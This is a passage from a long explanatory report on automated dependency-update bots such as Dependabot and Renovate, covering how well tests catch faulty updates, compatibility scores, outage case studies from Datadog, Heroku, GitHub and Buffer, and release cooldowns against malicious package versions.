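Uppdatera caught an average of 74% of the planted faults in direct dependencies and 64% of those in indirect ones. Many of its misses involved libraries that generate or load code while the program runs, including the popular Spring framework, because the tool can't detect calls made this way in advance.

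Uppdatera also flagged all four unsafe updates among the 22 real ones, along with 7 of the 15 safe ones. It detects that a function has changed but often can't determine whether the change matters. One false alarm came from an update that only moved some length checks into a separate function. With auto-merge, a tool like this would leave many harmless updates for a person to review. However, the path it reports would give that person specific code to look at, which a green build doesn't.

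### Are patch and minor releases safe?

Many projects auto-merge only patch and minor updates, since under semantic versioning these shouldn't break anything. Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser tested this in 2017 on releases up to 2011 from Maven Central, the main public registry for Java libraries. They concluded that breaking changes were widespread whatever the version number. Ochoa and colleagues repeated the study, first on the same releases and then on a larger set running to 2018.

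| Share of releases with a breaking change | Raemaekers and colleagues, to 2011 | Ochoa and colleagues, same collection | Ochoa and colleagues, to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 36% | 73% | 62% |
| Minor | 36% | 50% | 38% |
| Patch | 24% | 24% | 15% |
| Below version 1.0.0 | Not counted | 39% | 27% |

The original study found that minor releases were as likely as major ones to contain a breaking change, while the replication by Ochoa and colleagues found a clear difference. Ochoa and colleagues used a more accurate detection tool and kept only libraries that at least one outside project used, which excluded most of the collection. They also ignored changes to parts of a library that its developers had marked as experimental or internal. These choices make the replication a better guide to the libraries that a bot is likely to update.

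Ochoa and colleagues reject the earlier conclusion and report that 83% of releases follow semantic versioning. That figure counts every major release and every release below version 1.0.0 as compliant, even if it contains breaking changes. They also found a breaking change in 38% of minor releases, which is more relevant to a project deciding whether to auto-merge minor updates, and the earlier study found a similar share. Compliance has improved, though, with the share of minor and patch releases that contain a breaking change falling from 68% in 2005 to 16% in 2018.

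A breaking change in a library affects only projects that use the changed part. Ochoa and colleagues checked 293,817 projects that depended on the libraries they studied and found that breaking changes affected only 7.9% of them. Most of the changes were in code that none of these projects used. However, the study covers only changes that stop compiled code from linking, such as removed functions, so it would miss a change in behavior like that of the payment library that starts replying "succeeded".

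*I depended on you and you broke me* (2023) ran the tests of JavaScript projects against new npm releases of their dependencies. It found that breaking changes in minor and patch releases, including some changes in behaviour, had affected 11.7% of the projects. The true share is probably higher, because breakage was found only if a project's own tests revealed it.

The 7.9% and 11.7% figures are percentages of projects affected, not the chance that a given update breaks a given project. The npm projects could have many dependencies, each with many releases, so the risk that a single minor or patch update introduces a fault that tests can detect should be well below 11.7%. How much undetected faults add to that risk is unknown.

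Restricting auto-merge to patch updates seems to help. In Hejderup and Gousios's small sample, none of the ten patch updates was unsafe, compared with four of the twelve larger ones. Minor updates are riskier, and a project with weak tests has little reason to trust them based on the version number alone.

### Borrowing other projects' test results

A project with weak tests can check Dependabot's compatibility score, which is the percentage of other projects' attempts at the same update that succeeded. An attempt counts only if the project's automated checks were passing before the update. It succeeds if they still pass afterwards, whether or not anyone merges the pull request. If 40 projects try to move a library from 2.3.0 to 2.3.4 and 38 of them pass, the score is 95%. Updates from 2.3.1 to 2.3.4 have a separate score, even though they end with the same library code. Dependabot displays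 "unknown" if there are fewer than five attempts.

Splitting the results by starting version leaves most scores without enough data. Only 17% of the 618,045 score records that Rombaut and colleagues obtained from Dependabot had the five attempts needed. They also matched records to the pull requests they had collected, which tended to involve more popular updates. The paper gives the share of these matched records with enough attempts as 57% in one place and 83% in another.

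*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* found scores to be far scarcer. Only 3.4% of its pull requests and 0.5% of the distinct version changes had one. Even among 20 very popular npm packages, the score was unknown for 98.5% of possible version changes. The studies differ partly because Rombaut and colleagues had only records with at least one attempt. But *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* also found scores missing for updates with plenty of test results, such as the move from 0.19.2 to 0.20.0 of axios, a package for making web requests. Dependabot's maintainers told the researchers that the reasons were confidential.

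About three quarters of the scores with enough data in Rombaut and colleagues' records were above 90%. This may mean that most updates work, but it also makes the score less useful for identifying those that don't.

The number of attempts matters too, and the badge doesn't show it. Suppose an update breaks one project in five. The first five projects to try it would all pass about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33), and the score would then be 100%. An update that passed in 99 of 100 projects would score 99%, although the evidence for it is much stronger. Rombaut and colleagues calculated a 90% confidence interval for each score based on at least five attempts. For half of these scores, one end of the interval was more than 15 percentage points from the score. They recommend showing the interval next to the score.

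Another suggestion is to pool results from similar starting versions. Combining starting versions that differ only in the patch number would raise the share of records with enough attempts from 17% to 39%, and combining minor versions as well would raise it to 68%, but the score would no longer describe the exact update being proposed.

Many projects' tests can also miss the same problem, and adding more attempts to the score wouldn't fix that. If a new release changes a function that most projects replace with a stand-in in their tests, hundreds of them could pass without running it. Whether a change does harm also depends on the project. Hejderup and Gousios describe a function that starts behaving differently for values above 50. A project that only passes it values below 20 can update safely, but one that passes it whatever users enter can't. A hundred successful updates in projects of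 the first kind are weak evidence that the update is safe for the second.

Developers seem to respond to low scores. In *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*, they merged 30% of updates that scored below 80%, compared with 80% of those that scored 100% and 70% of those with an unknown score. But an update that fails in many projects is also likely to fail in a developer's own project, so developers may have been reacting to their own tests.

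Rombaut and colleagues tried to predict which pull requests developers would merge. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the compatibility score alone reached 0.62. Adding the pooled scores and the project's own record of passing and merging earlier updates raised this to 0.78. A project's own history therefore looks like the better guide, although developers may merge updates that don't work.

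Renovate has a similar feature called Merge Confidence, which combines other projects' test results with the age of the release and the share of users who have adopted it. Adoption adds to the test results because people running the software can find faults that tests miss. A release that came out an hour ago will have few test results and few users.

### How many faulty updates pass?

These findings allow a rough estimate of what a green build is worth. Suppose that 5% of a project's updates are faulty, and that its tests catch 47% of those and never fail on a good update. Out of 500 updates, 25 are faulty. The tests catch about 12 of them and miss about 13. They also pass all 475 good updates, so there are about 488 green builds, and 2.7% of them are false passes. In general, if f is the share of updates that are faulty and c is the share of faults that the tests catch:

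faulty share of green builds = f(1 − c) / (1 − fc)

Here that is 0.0265 / 0.9765, or 2.7%. A green build has therefore cut the risk from 5% to 2.7%, a little less than half. The result depends on both inputs:

| Updates that are faulty | Faults the tests catch | Green builds that are faulty | Faults merged in 500 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 2.7% | 13 |
| 5% | 25% | 3.8% | 19 |
| 5% | 80% | 1.0% | 5 |
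| 1% | 47% | 0.5% | 3 |

The 5% is an assumption, because none of these studies measured how often an update breaks the project that receives it, including failures that no test detects. The 47% is a measurement, but of simple faults planted in code that the tests already reached. The second row uses roughly the estimate that accounts for library calls the tests never make. The third row uses about the figure that the best quarter of projects met or exceeded for direct dependencies.

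The median project gets about two pull requests a week, so 500 updates would take nearly five years, and the first row would mean two or three merged faults a year. Many teams would accept that in exchange for up-to-date libraries, depending on what the software does. But the developer who reported merging about 60 dependencies a day would merge a fault or two every day, and would presumably have noticed. For updates like theirs, the true fault rate is probably much lower than 5%, or most of the faults do no visible harm. Updates to development tools, which account for many of Dependabot's pull requests, could fit either explanation.

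Several developers in the same survey said that Dependabot works well only for projects with good tests. One said that 99.99% of their updates merged automatically and that they almost never had to look at them. The table supports the point about good tests, since raising the catch rate from 47% to 80% removes more than half of the merged faults. But a high rate of automatic merging doesn't show that a project's tests are good, because a project whose tests check almost nothing would also merge nearly everything.

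### Failures that have nothing to do with the update

In practice, tests sometimes fail on good updates. A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code, often because it depends on timing or on a network service. If flaky tests made 2% of the builds for good updates fail, the example would have nine or ten false failures in addition to the 12 real ones, so nearly half of the failed builds would be false alarms. The share of false alarms grows as faulty updates become rarer. If only 1% of updates were faulty, there would be about ten false failures and two or three real ones.

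Failed builds are also hard to interpret afterwards. CHAINS, a research project at KTH in Stockholm, collected 5,364 pull requests in which a Java project's build had failed after a dependency update. The researchers rebuilt each project before and after the change, and could reproduce a passing build followed by a failing one in 571 cases. They list flaky tests and dependence on the surrounding environment among the obstacles. The other 89% weren't necessarily false alarms, since an old version of a project may no longer build for unrelated reasons.

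Developers who expect false alarms may stop taking failures seriously. Rombaut and colleagues found that developers merged 28% of the Dependabot pull requests whose checks had failed. The researchers attribute this to developers often knowing that the failure was unrelated to the update. That may be right in most cases, but a developer used to ignoring failing tests can also overlook a real fault.

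Running a failed build again is safer than ignoring it. If flaky tests make 2% of runs fail and each run is independent, the chance that a good update fails three times in a row is less than one in 100,000. An update that removes a function the tests call will fail every time. But some real faults are intermittent too. For example, a new release may occasionally return results in the wrong order. If such a fault makes half of all runs fail, a project that allows three attempts and accepts any pass will merge the update 87.5% of the time.

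## How have automated updates broken builds and services?

Broken builds are easy to find because failed checks stay visible on a pull request. An update that passes its checks and then breaks a service usually leaves no public trace unless someone writes about it. The few first-hand accounts range from a mistyped version number in one developer's project to outages that lasted about a day. In each case, someone relied on a wrong assumption.

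### A mistyped version number and a misleading title

Connor Tumbleson runs an open-source PHP project called Leaf, whose tests execute every line of its code. He writes on his blog, *Ramblings of a Tampa engineer*, that he let Dependabot merge any update that passed the tests because of this coverage. He set the bot to check for new versions daily at 4 a.m. New York time.

In the first month or so, Dependabot moved laravel/horizon, a package for managing background jobs, from version 5.14.2 to 515.0. The publisher had evidently meant 5.15 and misplaced the dot. Packagist, the main public registry for PHP packages, still includes 515.0 in its *laravel/horizon statistics*.

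Leaf's tests passed, probably correctly, since the release presumably contained the code intended for 5.15. The publisher then removed the tag, the label that marks a commit as a release, which left Leaf depending on a version that no longer existed. Later updates failed because the package manager couldn't find it. Tumbleson traced the problem and installed the right version by hand, but left auto-merge on.

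Dependabot had treated the highest version number as the newest release, and no test of the code can show that this is wrong. A project that auto-merges only minor and patch updates would have left this update for a person to review, because going from 5 to 515 counts as a major update. The reviewer would probably have noticed that the package had skipped 509 major versions.

A pull request's title may also not match its contents. In the issue thread *PR gets auto-merged with changed version in title, but not changed contents*, Renovate users reported that the bot had put a newer version number in a pull request's title without pushing the matching change to the branch. The pull request then merged automatically with its old contents. One participant suggested that Renovate should leave the pull request alone whenever it fails to update the branch.

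In such a case, any passing checks apply to the old contents, so the merge itself may do no harm. The risk is that people assume the title matches the diff. If the newer version fixed a vulnerability, the project's history would show the fix, but the project would still use the vulnerable release. Renovate would probably propose the missing update again on a later run, but until then anyone who checked only the titles would think the project was safe.

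### Passing every check and failing in production

The clearest report of an automated update harming users comes from Spotify, which runs nearly 3,000 production services. Its in-house system makes large-scale changes across them every day, and most of these changes merge automatically after passing safety checks. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (September 2026), Tyson Singer, the company's head of technology and platforms, writes that an automated dependency upgrade that year passed the checks but failed in production and affected users.

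Singer doesn't name the library or the fault, or say how engineers found and reversed the problem or how long it lasted. He says that in response, Spotify is strengthening its safeguards, expanding its ability to roll back changes, and scheduling automated changes for the working hours of the teams that own the affected services. Only the first measure is meant to stop faulty updates from getting through. The other two make it easier to deal with those that do, which suggests Spotify no longer assumes an update is safe to release because it has passed the checks.

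Other organisations also restrict auto-merge to working hours. The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* explains that a bot approves these merges only during the working day, Monday to Friday, so that someone is more likely to be able to revert a bad one. Britain's Office of the Public Guardian recommends against auto-merge. It wants somebody to be responsible for each change all the way to production, and worries in particular about merges on bank holidays or out of hours. Tumbleson, however, likes waking up to find that his project has already merged a few updates. That preference is reasonable for Leaf, where he reports no harm to users, but would be a poor one for a payment system.

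A developer on the podcast *Elixir Mix* described a smaller failure of the same kind. A team updated several dependencies, including Tesla, a library for making web requests in the Elixir programming language. The tests passed, and the software worked in staging, a copy of the production system used for final testing. In production, the new version of Tesla subtly broke the connection to Google, although publishing still worked. Few people used the system, so the harm was small.

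The developer described this as the team's own update, so a bot may not have been involved. Either way, the mistake would have been to assume that tests or staging would reveal a fault in the connection to an outside service. The fake payment library in the earlier example shows one way such a fault can stay hidden.

### One service's update, another service's outage

Buffer, which makes software for scheduling social media posts, keeps the code for many of its services in one repository with a shared lockfile. In 2026 someone merged a dependency change meant for one backend service. According to Buffer, the change unexpectedly rewrote the lockfile, which altered the package versions that unrelated code used.

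One of the affected programs was the frontend of Publish, the tool Buffer's customers use to write and schedule posts. The frontend crashed in the browser and never got past the loading screen. Publish was completely unavailable for about 25 minutes, although the backend services stayed healthy and customers lost no content. Buffer doesn't say which checks the change had passed or whether a bot had made it.

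The responders saw that the error came from the frontend, found the dependency change and merged a revert. The first deployment had no effect because the revert changed only the lockfile, which didn't trigger a frontend rebuild in Buffer's deployment system. The broken version stayed live until a second deployment fixed it.

Unexpectedly, the dependency change affected more than the service it was meant for, and merging the revert didn't put the fix into production. A team could easily miss the second problem in advance, because it may rarely need to deploy a change that touches only the lockfile. Buffer says it is closing the gap in its build triggers, and it recommends closer review and more testing when a small intended change alters thousands of lines in a lockfile.

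A stricter policy would reject every update that changes packages nobody meant to update. GOV.UK tried this with its merge service, which at first skipped any pull request that also changed an indirect dependency outside an approved list. *ADR 4* (2023), which records the team's decision to drop the rule, reports that the service merged only one pull request in its first three months. Most of Dependabot's pull requests included several such changes, because Ruby's package manager makes them by default. Lockfile side effects are therefore too common to justify blocking an update on their own. The size of the lockfile change, which Buffer suggests watching, may be a more practical warning sign.

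### GitHub's unpinned dependency

Some automated updates reach production without a pull request. On 4 June 2026 this happened to Copilot code review, GitHub's AI service for reviewing pull requests. The service's workflow always used the latest release of one of its dependencies, and a new release was incompatible with the workflow's environment. GitHub (2026) acknowledges in its June availability report that the workflow picked up the release without sufficient compatibility checks.

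Between 17:30 and 18:55 UTC, an average of 81.6% of review requests failed, or about 36,800 in total. Many of the affected jobs kept running until they timed out instead of stopping with an error. GitHub doesn't explain in its report how engineers found the cause. Engineers removed the faulty version and redeployed the service, and new reviews began to recover at 18:44. In its live updates, *Copilot Code Review Failing* (2026), GitHub warned customers that they might need to request their reviews again.

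The workflow depended on every new release being compatible with GitHub's environment. GitHub is now pinning the dependency, which means naming an exact version and changing it only on purpose. It is also adding compatibility checks, shorter time limits and better monitoring for reviews that never finish. If the version had been pinned from the start, a bot could have proposed the new release in a pull request. Even a simple test in the same environment would probably have caught a fault that stopped four out of five reviews.

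### Datadog, March 2023

In March 2023, an automatic operating-system update took down Datadog, a service that companies use to monitor their systems, in five regions across three cloud providers. The update was a security patch for systemd, a program that starts and supervises other programs on most Linux machines. Datadog's servers ran Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with the default settings for automatic upgrades, and installed the patch between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC on 8 March, the day after its release.

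The patch bypassed Datadog's usual process for changes, which Bernaille (2023) describes in *2023-03-08 incident*. Datadog normally rolls out an update to experimental machines, then staging machines, then one group of production machines in its smallest region, and then gradually everywhere else. It waits between a week and a month after each step. Datadog thought of this process as the way it updated its servers, and had left Ubuntu's automatic upgrades on because they had never caused trouble.

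The fault itself depended on the order in which two programs started:

1. The part of systemd that manages network settings deletes any routing rules it doesn't recognise when it starts. Routing rules tell a machine where to send network traffic.
2. When a machine boots, this program starts first. Cilium, which connects the software running on Datadog's machines, adds its own routing rules afterwards, so there is nothing for systemd to delete.
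3. Installing the patch restarted the systemd program on machines that were already running. Cilium's rules were in place by then, and systemd deleted them.
4. The machines lost their network connections.

Datadog had been testing this version of Ubuntu since June 2022 and using it in production since November, but no systemd patch had come out in that time. New and rebooted machines both worked. Datadog normally replaces machines instead of patching them while they run, so the same patch would probably have caused no failures under that process. The company's tests would also have passed, and the results would have been accurate for machines updated in the normal way.

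The outage disconnected more than 60% of Datadog's machines by Bernaille's count, or 50% to 60% of its production nodes according to a later Datadog post. Monitoring alerted staff within three minutes of the first faulty upgrade, but Datadog's timeline of its response shows that they identified the automatic upgrades as the trigger only at 11:36, more than five and a half hours after the outage began. Lê-Quôc (2023), in *2023-03-08 Incident*, explains that the responders were confused to see separate regions fail together. None of them knew that every region had the same default upgrade time.

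Undoing the update wouldn't have restored the deleted rules. On Google Cloud and Azure, staff could restart the disconnected machines and recover their data. Amazon's cloud had automatically replaced many of the machines, which erased their local disks, so Datadog had to rebuild that data. All its services were running again after about 27 hours, and processing the backlog of data took nearly another day.

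Datadog had designed its regions to fail independently, but they failed together because they shared an automatic upgrade time. Afterwards, Datadog turned off the automatic upgrades, which duplicated its own process for security patches, and checked its infrastructure for similar update channels. It also configured systemd not to change other programs' routing rules.

The years without trouble were poor evidence that automatic upgrades were safe, because no patch in that time had restarted this program on machines running the new version of Ubuntu. Likewise, a project that has auto-merged hundreds of small updates without incident has little evidence of how it will handle the first one that changes something in a way its tests don't cover.

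### Heroku, June 2025

Heroku, which hosts other companies' applications, had a very similar outage on 10 June 2025. An automated operating-system update ran on production machines, where it should have been disabled, and restarted their networking services (Heroku, 2025). An old script added the necessary network routes only when a machine first booted, so the routes were missing after the restart and customers' applications could no longer make outbound connections.

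Heroku mentions no test of the update before it reached production. It also ran its internal tools and public status page on the affected machines, which slowed the investigation and communication with customers. Engineers compared working and broken machines and found the missing routes at 11:54 UTC, nearly six hours after the problems began. They identified the package upgrade as the trigger at 13:42.

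To stop the upgrades from spreading, Heroku had to ask an outside vendor to cancel the token that authorised them, which took until 19:18. Heroku then restarted customers' applications across all its machines. Some customers had up to 24 hours of downtime.

Orosz (2025), in *Why reliability is hard at scale*, argues that the cause of Heroku's outage was almost certainly the same one Datadog had described two years earlier. Heroku used the same version of Ubuntu as Datadog, and a new systemd patch had come out the day before the outage. Users of Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, also reported that the patch had removed their network rules. Heroku doesn't name the package, so this is an inference, though a strong one.

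Heroku had assumed that automatic updates were off. It later reported that it had permanently stopped its vendor's unattended upgrades and checked its system images for anything else that could change them. It had also added scripts to repair the network setup after a restart, and was looking into monitoring to detect machines drifting from their intended configuration. Monitoring matters because a setting that is turned off may not stay off, and not everyone who can change the machines may respect it.

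### What a pull request adds

Datadog and Heroku knew within hours which machines were broken, but took much longer to learn that software on those machines had changed. A pull request would have given them a dated record of the change and the packages it affected. At Buffer, the dependency change was in the repository's history, and staff found it, reverted it and restored the service within about 25 minutes.

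Much of that difference comes from the size of the outages. Buffer had one broken frontend, while Datadog had tens of thousands of disconnected machines, and Heroku's own tools were down. GitHub also recovered fairly quickly in June 2026, even though it had no pull request to revert. So these cases show only where a pull request would have helped, not how much time it saves.

Tumbleson also found it much easier to tell which update had broken Leaf's build when each update had its own pull request than when all packages were upgraded together every few weeks.

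A revert undoes only the change to the files. It doesn't restore deleted routing rules or lost data, and at Buffer it didn't reach users until someone deployed it again. If a faulty library has written bad records to a database, reverting the library stops new damage but leaves the bad records in place. Teams that count on reverts as their safeguard for auto-merge would do well to practise them, including one that changes only the lockfile, and confirm that they reach production.

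### Why there is no failure rate

The documented cases also vary in how much they have to do with update bots:

| Case | What made the change | Assumption that failed | Reported effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | Dependabot, with auto-merge | The highest version number is the newest release | None |
| Renovate users | Renovate, with auto-merge | The title matches the change | None |
| Spotify | An automated upgrade | Passing the checks makes an update safe to release | Some, duration not given |
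| *Elixir Mix* developer | Apparently the team | Tests and staging would show a fault in the connection to Google | Small |
| Buffer | Not stated | A change for one service affects only that service, and a merged revert is live | Publish down for about 25 minutes |
| GitHub | A workflow that used the latest release | New releases are compatible | About 36,800 failed reviews |
| Datadog | Ubuntu's automatic upgrades | Separate regions fail separately | All services restored after about 27 hours |
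| Heroku | An automatic upgrade by a vendor | Automatic upgrades were off | Up to 24 hours of downtime |

Only the first two cases are confirmed to involve an update bot's pull request that merged automatically and then caused trouble, and neither report mentions harm to users. Spotify's is the only case in which an automated dependency upgrade is known to have passed its checks and then affected users, but Singer doesn't say whether that upgrade merged without a person's approval.

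The public record doesn't provide the counts of failures and updates needed to calculate a failure rate. Companies with many paying customers often publish reports on large outages, but a small team whose website shows the wrong prices for an hour will usually fix it without publishing a report. A project may also revert a bad update with a short commit message that doesn't mention the bot. As for the count of updates, Spotify doesn't say how many upgrades its system merged successfully, and GitHub doesn't say how many earlier releases its workflow had used without trouble.

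Open-source projects publish releases with regressions every day, according to the abstract of *Early warning signs for open source breakages*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM that drew on Renovate. In the best case, a user with good tests notices the fault and the library's maintainer fixes it before many people have upgraded. Such cases leave a closed issue in the library's repository but no incident report.

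Projects had merged more than seven million pull requests from the original Dependabot by the time GitHub retired it. If one in 10,000 had caused an outage, that bot alone would have caused about 700 outages. There are only a handful of public accounts of such failures, which could mean that they are much rarer than one in 10,000 or that almost nobody reports them.

These incidents also can't show whether updates made through pull requests are safer. The two longest outages here came from updates made without a pull request, but those updates changed the operating system on thousands of machines at once, whereas a typical bot's pull request changes one library in one project.

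## Why do the bots now wait before proposing a release?

The updates described so far did harm by accident, but an attacker can also take over a library and publish a malicious version. A bot that reacts to every release within minutes will offer that version to thousands of projects. Most malicious releases of popular packages are noticed and removed from the registry within hours. Since July 2026, Dependabot has therefore waited at least three days by default before proposing a new version.

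### Why a malicious release passes the tests

In September 2025 an attacker phished one maintainer's npm login and published altered versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages. According to GitHub, these packages together get more than two billion downloads a week. The added code rewrote cryptocurrency wallet addresses in any browser app that loaded it.

Tests check that software does what the project needs, but they rarely check that it does nothing else. The Chalk library, for example, colours text in a terminal, and a malicious version that still does this would pass a test of the coloured text. Better tests therefore help much less against a malicious release than against a breaking update.

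A malicious update can do damage even while it is being tested. In July 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of eslint-config-prettier, a settings package for ESLint, with a script that runs during installation. As the security company ReversingLabs notes, a test run usually begins by installing the dependencies, so the malware starts before the first test. GitHub's build machines are new for every run, which limits the harm, but a company's own build machine may stay infected and may hold tokens for publishing the company's code. This malware worked only on Windows, so a build on Linux would probably have passed with no sign of it.

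The malware's access also depends on which event triggers the workflow. According to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*, a workflow triggered by GitHub's ordinary pull-request event gets read-only access and no stored secrets, whereas one triggered by the related `pull_request_target` event can expose every stored secret. A malicious update can therefore do harm even if nobody merges its pull request, which is a good reason to delay the pull request as well as the merge.

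### What the bots did with axios

The altered versions of chalk and debug were online for about two hours. GitHub says this is long enough for a bot to open a pull request, but doesn't report how many bots did. There are better figures for axios, which gets about 100 million downloads a week, according to Cisco Talos.

On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios from its lead maintainer's account (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, *A Difference Without a Distinction*). These versions brought in another package that installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*).

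In the earliest case GitGuardian found, Dependabot added a malicious version to a public repository five minutes after the upload. At least 895 public repositories adopted a malicious version, and 527 of them were still available when GitGuardian analysed them. Of these, 313 had received the change as a direct push to a branch. The other 214 had received it through pull requests. Bots had opened 154 of those pull requests, including 111 from Dependabot and 30 from Renovate. Projects merged 95 of the bots' pull requests, using a bot to merge 50 of them.

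One of these projects was JHipster's generator, a tool that creates web applications. Dependabot proposed the update 40 minutes after the upload, and a workflow merged it within the next 16 minutes. GitHub was worried about this kind of spread when it left auto-merge out of Dependabot.

JHipster's workflow merged every update except major ones, which is a common safeguard. But the malicious version of axios was numbered 1.14.1, so it looked like a patch. The attacker's other version, 0.30.4, looked like a patch to an older line of axios. Restricting auto-merge to small updates reduces the risk from honest publishers, but an attacker can choose a version number that the rule allows.

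GitGuardian's figures count repositories, not infected machines. A project can record a bad version in its lockfile without anyone installing it before the registry removes it. But the figures also exclude private repositories, where most companies keep their code.

The earlier eslint-config-prettier attack followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The malicious versions were online for just under three hours. At Dott, a company that runs shared bicycles, Dependabot proposed one of them and another bot approved and merged it. Dott's automation later replaced it with a clean version published three days afterwards. ReversingLabs found malicious versions in 46 lockfiles on GitHub, including one in a Microsoft project.

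GitGuardian describes another route in the attack on trivy-action, a component that projects use in their GitHub workflows. Careful projects pin such a component to the hash of one exact commit, so that nobody can change the code they run. In a few cases Renovate opened a pull request that replaced the hash with that of the malicious commit, although the version number stayed the same. The changed workflow then ran during the pull request's tests. GitGuardian recommends that projects stop Renovate from changing a hash unless the version changes too.

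### From withdrawn packages to malicious ones

The delay was originally meant mainly to protect projects from withdrawn releases, rather than from attackers. Tanaka and colleagues trace it to 2019, when Renovate introduced a setting called stabilityDays. The npm registry lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of releasing it, which can break the build of a project that has already adopted the withdrawn version. Leaf had this problem with the mistyped version of a PHP package. Waiting three days lets npm's withdrawal period pass before the bot proposes the release.

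Dependabot gained a similar option in July 2025, called cooldown, and GitHub presented it mainly as a defence against supply-chain attacks, meaning attacks that reach a project through the code it depends on. It also promised fewer pull requests. A maintainer adds a few lines to the existing configuration:

```yaml
    cooldown:
      default-days: 7
      semver-major-days: 21
      exclude:
        - "@mycompany/*"
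```

Here Dependabot waits seven days after most releases and 21 days after a major one. It doesn't wait for packages that the company publishes itself.

William Woodruff's essay *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* popularized the idea in November 2025. Woodruff looked at ten attacks and found that in eight of them the malicious release was available for less than a week. By his count, a 14-day delay would have stopped all but one of the ten. The developer and blogger Willison (2025) recommended the essay, noting that people who apply upgrades on release day are most at risk.

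Package managers, the programs that download and install dependencies, also added delays. These matter because Dependabot's setting affects only its own pull requests and doesn't stop a developer from installing the newest version by hand. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, relays a request that all package managers accept one common setting for the delay, for example seven days.

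The tools differ in how strictly they enforce the delay. According to Santos-Grueiro, the JavaScript package manager pnpm has had a one-day delay by default since version 11, but it installs a newer release if no suitable version is old enough, unless the user has set the delay explicitly.

Dependabot's delay became the default on 14 July 2026. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) says that projects can change its length or opt out.

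### How much does three days prevent?

Suppose 10,000 projects use a library, and each has a bot that checks for new versions once a day, at times spread evenly around the clock. An attacker publishes a malicious release, and the registry removes it two hours later. Two hours is a twelfth of a day, so about 830 of the bots find the release and propose it. If 8% of those pull requests merge automatically, roughly the share that *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* found, nearly 70 projects merge the attacker's code without anyone looking at it. With a three-day delay, no bot proposes the release, because the registry removes it before it is old enough to propose.

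In general, if a release stays online for L hours, each bot checks every T hours and the delay is D hours, the share of projects that see it is:

(L − D) / T, but never less than 0 or more than 1

| Release stays online for | Projects offered it with no delay | Projects offered it with a three-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 833 | 0 |
| 1 day | 10,000 | 0 |
| 3 days and 2 hours | 10,000 | 833 |
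| 5 weeks | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A delay fully protects projects from releases that are removed before it ends, but gives them almost no protection from releases that stay online for at least a day afterwards. Checking weekly instead, with no delay, would cut the first figure from 833 to about 119, but would still offer the release to every project if it stayed online for a week.

In practice, checks aren't spread so evenly. If every project checked at the same hour, a release that was available for only two hours could reach all of them or none. The example also assumes that someone would remove the release after two hours no matter how many projects were waiting. Critics of cooldowns dispute that assumption.

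GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents involving malicious releases between 2018 and 2026. Registries pulled the malicious versions of axios, Solana web3.js, ua-parser-js and Ledger Connect Kit within hours. GitHub concludes that a delay could have filtered out most of these short-lived releases, but it doesn't give an exact count or list how long each one lasted.

Santos-Grueiro gives firmer numbers, based on his reconstruction of 12 attacks, ten on npm and two on Python's registry. The attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases of existing packages. A strictly enforced one-day delay would have kept out 36 of them, so a three-day delay would have kept out at least that many.

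Most of the benefit comes from the first day, so the case for waiting three or seven days depends on how much a project values the last few releases. Some extra time also helps because first reports can be wrong. StepSecurity initially warned about four versions of eslint-config-prettier, including 10.1.6. Six days after the attack, JFrog's *eslint-config-prettier Hijack* (2025) reported that 10.1.6 was safe.

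These samples contain only attacks that somebody discovered and wrote about, so they leave out any malicious release that nobody has found yet, which may have been online for years. The figures therefore show that known attacks of this kind tend to be short, but not that attacks in general are.

### Why security updates don't wait

GitHub exempts security updates from the delay, so Dependabot still proposes them as soon as an advisory comes out. Running a version with no known vulnerability for three more days usually does little harm, but Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* notes that delaying a security update would hold back a fix for a publicly known flaw, which attackers can read about.

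The exemption works only if there is an advisory. A publisher may fix a vulnerability without announcing it, or announce it several days after the release. Until the advisory appears, Dependabot cannot identify the new version as urgent and delays it like any other.

Attackers could also exploit the exemption. In *on dependency cooldowns*, the pseudonymous critic insanitybit (2025) describes how someone who controls a package could publish a malicious version and then register a vulnerability in the previous one. Bots would then propose the malicious version as a fix without waiting. The attacker would have to get the false report into the advisory database, and that would draw attention to the new release. None of the attacks described here worked this way, but if one did, no delay would protect a project that auto-merges security updates.

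### Who chose to wait

Few projects had turned on the delay before it became the default. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular, active repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135, about 9%, set a cooldown between July 2025 and the end of April 2026. Adoption rose fastest in March and April 2026, possibly because of the axios attack.

The researchers identified a motive for 92 of the 135 adoptions, and security was a motive in 83 of those. It was the only motive in 75, of which 43 followed a warning from a linter, a program that checks code or configuration files for known problems. Many maintainers seem to have accepted a tool's recommendation without working out how long they needed to wait.

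Seven days was by far the most common delay. The researchers counted each package ecosystem in a repository separately, and 157 of the 244 with a general delay set it to seven days. The rest ranged from two to 42 days. All six times a project later lengthened its general delay, it went from three or four days to seven. Linters may partly explain why seven is so common, since a Datadog rule asks for at least seven days. Datadog justifies the rule by the number of pull requests and the cost of testing them. Tanaka and colleagues don't claim that either three or seven days is the best choice.

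Projects with auto-merge have the most to gain from a delay, but they weren't clearly more likely to use one. GitHub's auto-merge was active on at least one Dependabot pull request in 20% of the repositories that adopted a cooldown and 13% of those that didn't. The gap could be due to chance, and it disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for other differences between the projects. The researchers couldn't detect auto-merging done through third-party apps, so the true pattern might be different.

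Setting the delay by hand also went wrong at times. One project wrote `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, and Dependabot kept proposing updates without waiting. Three repositories belonging to Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, removed the setting while investigating why Dependabot's pull requests weren't opening, and later restored it. A built-in default avoids the spelling mistake and also covers the other 91% of projects.

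### What a delay misses

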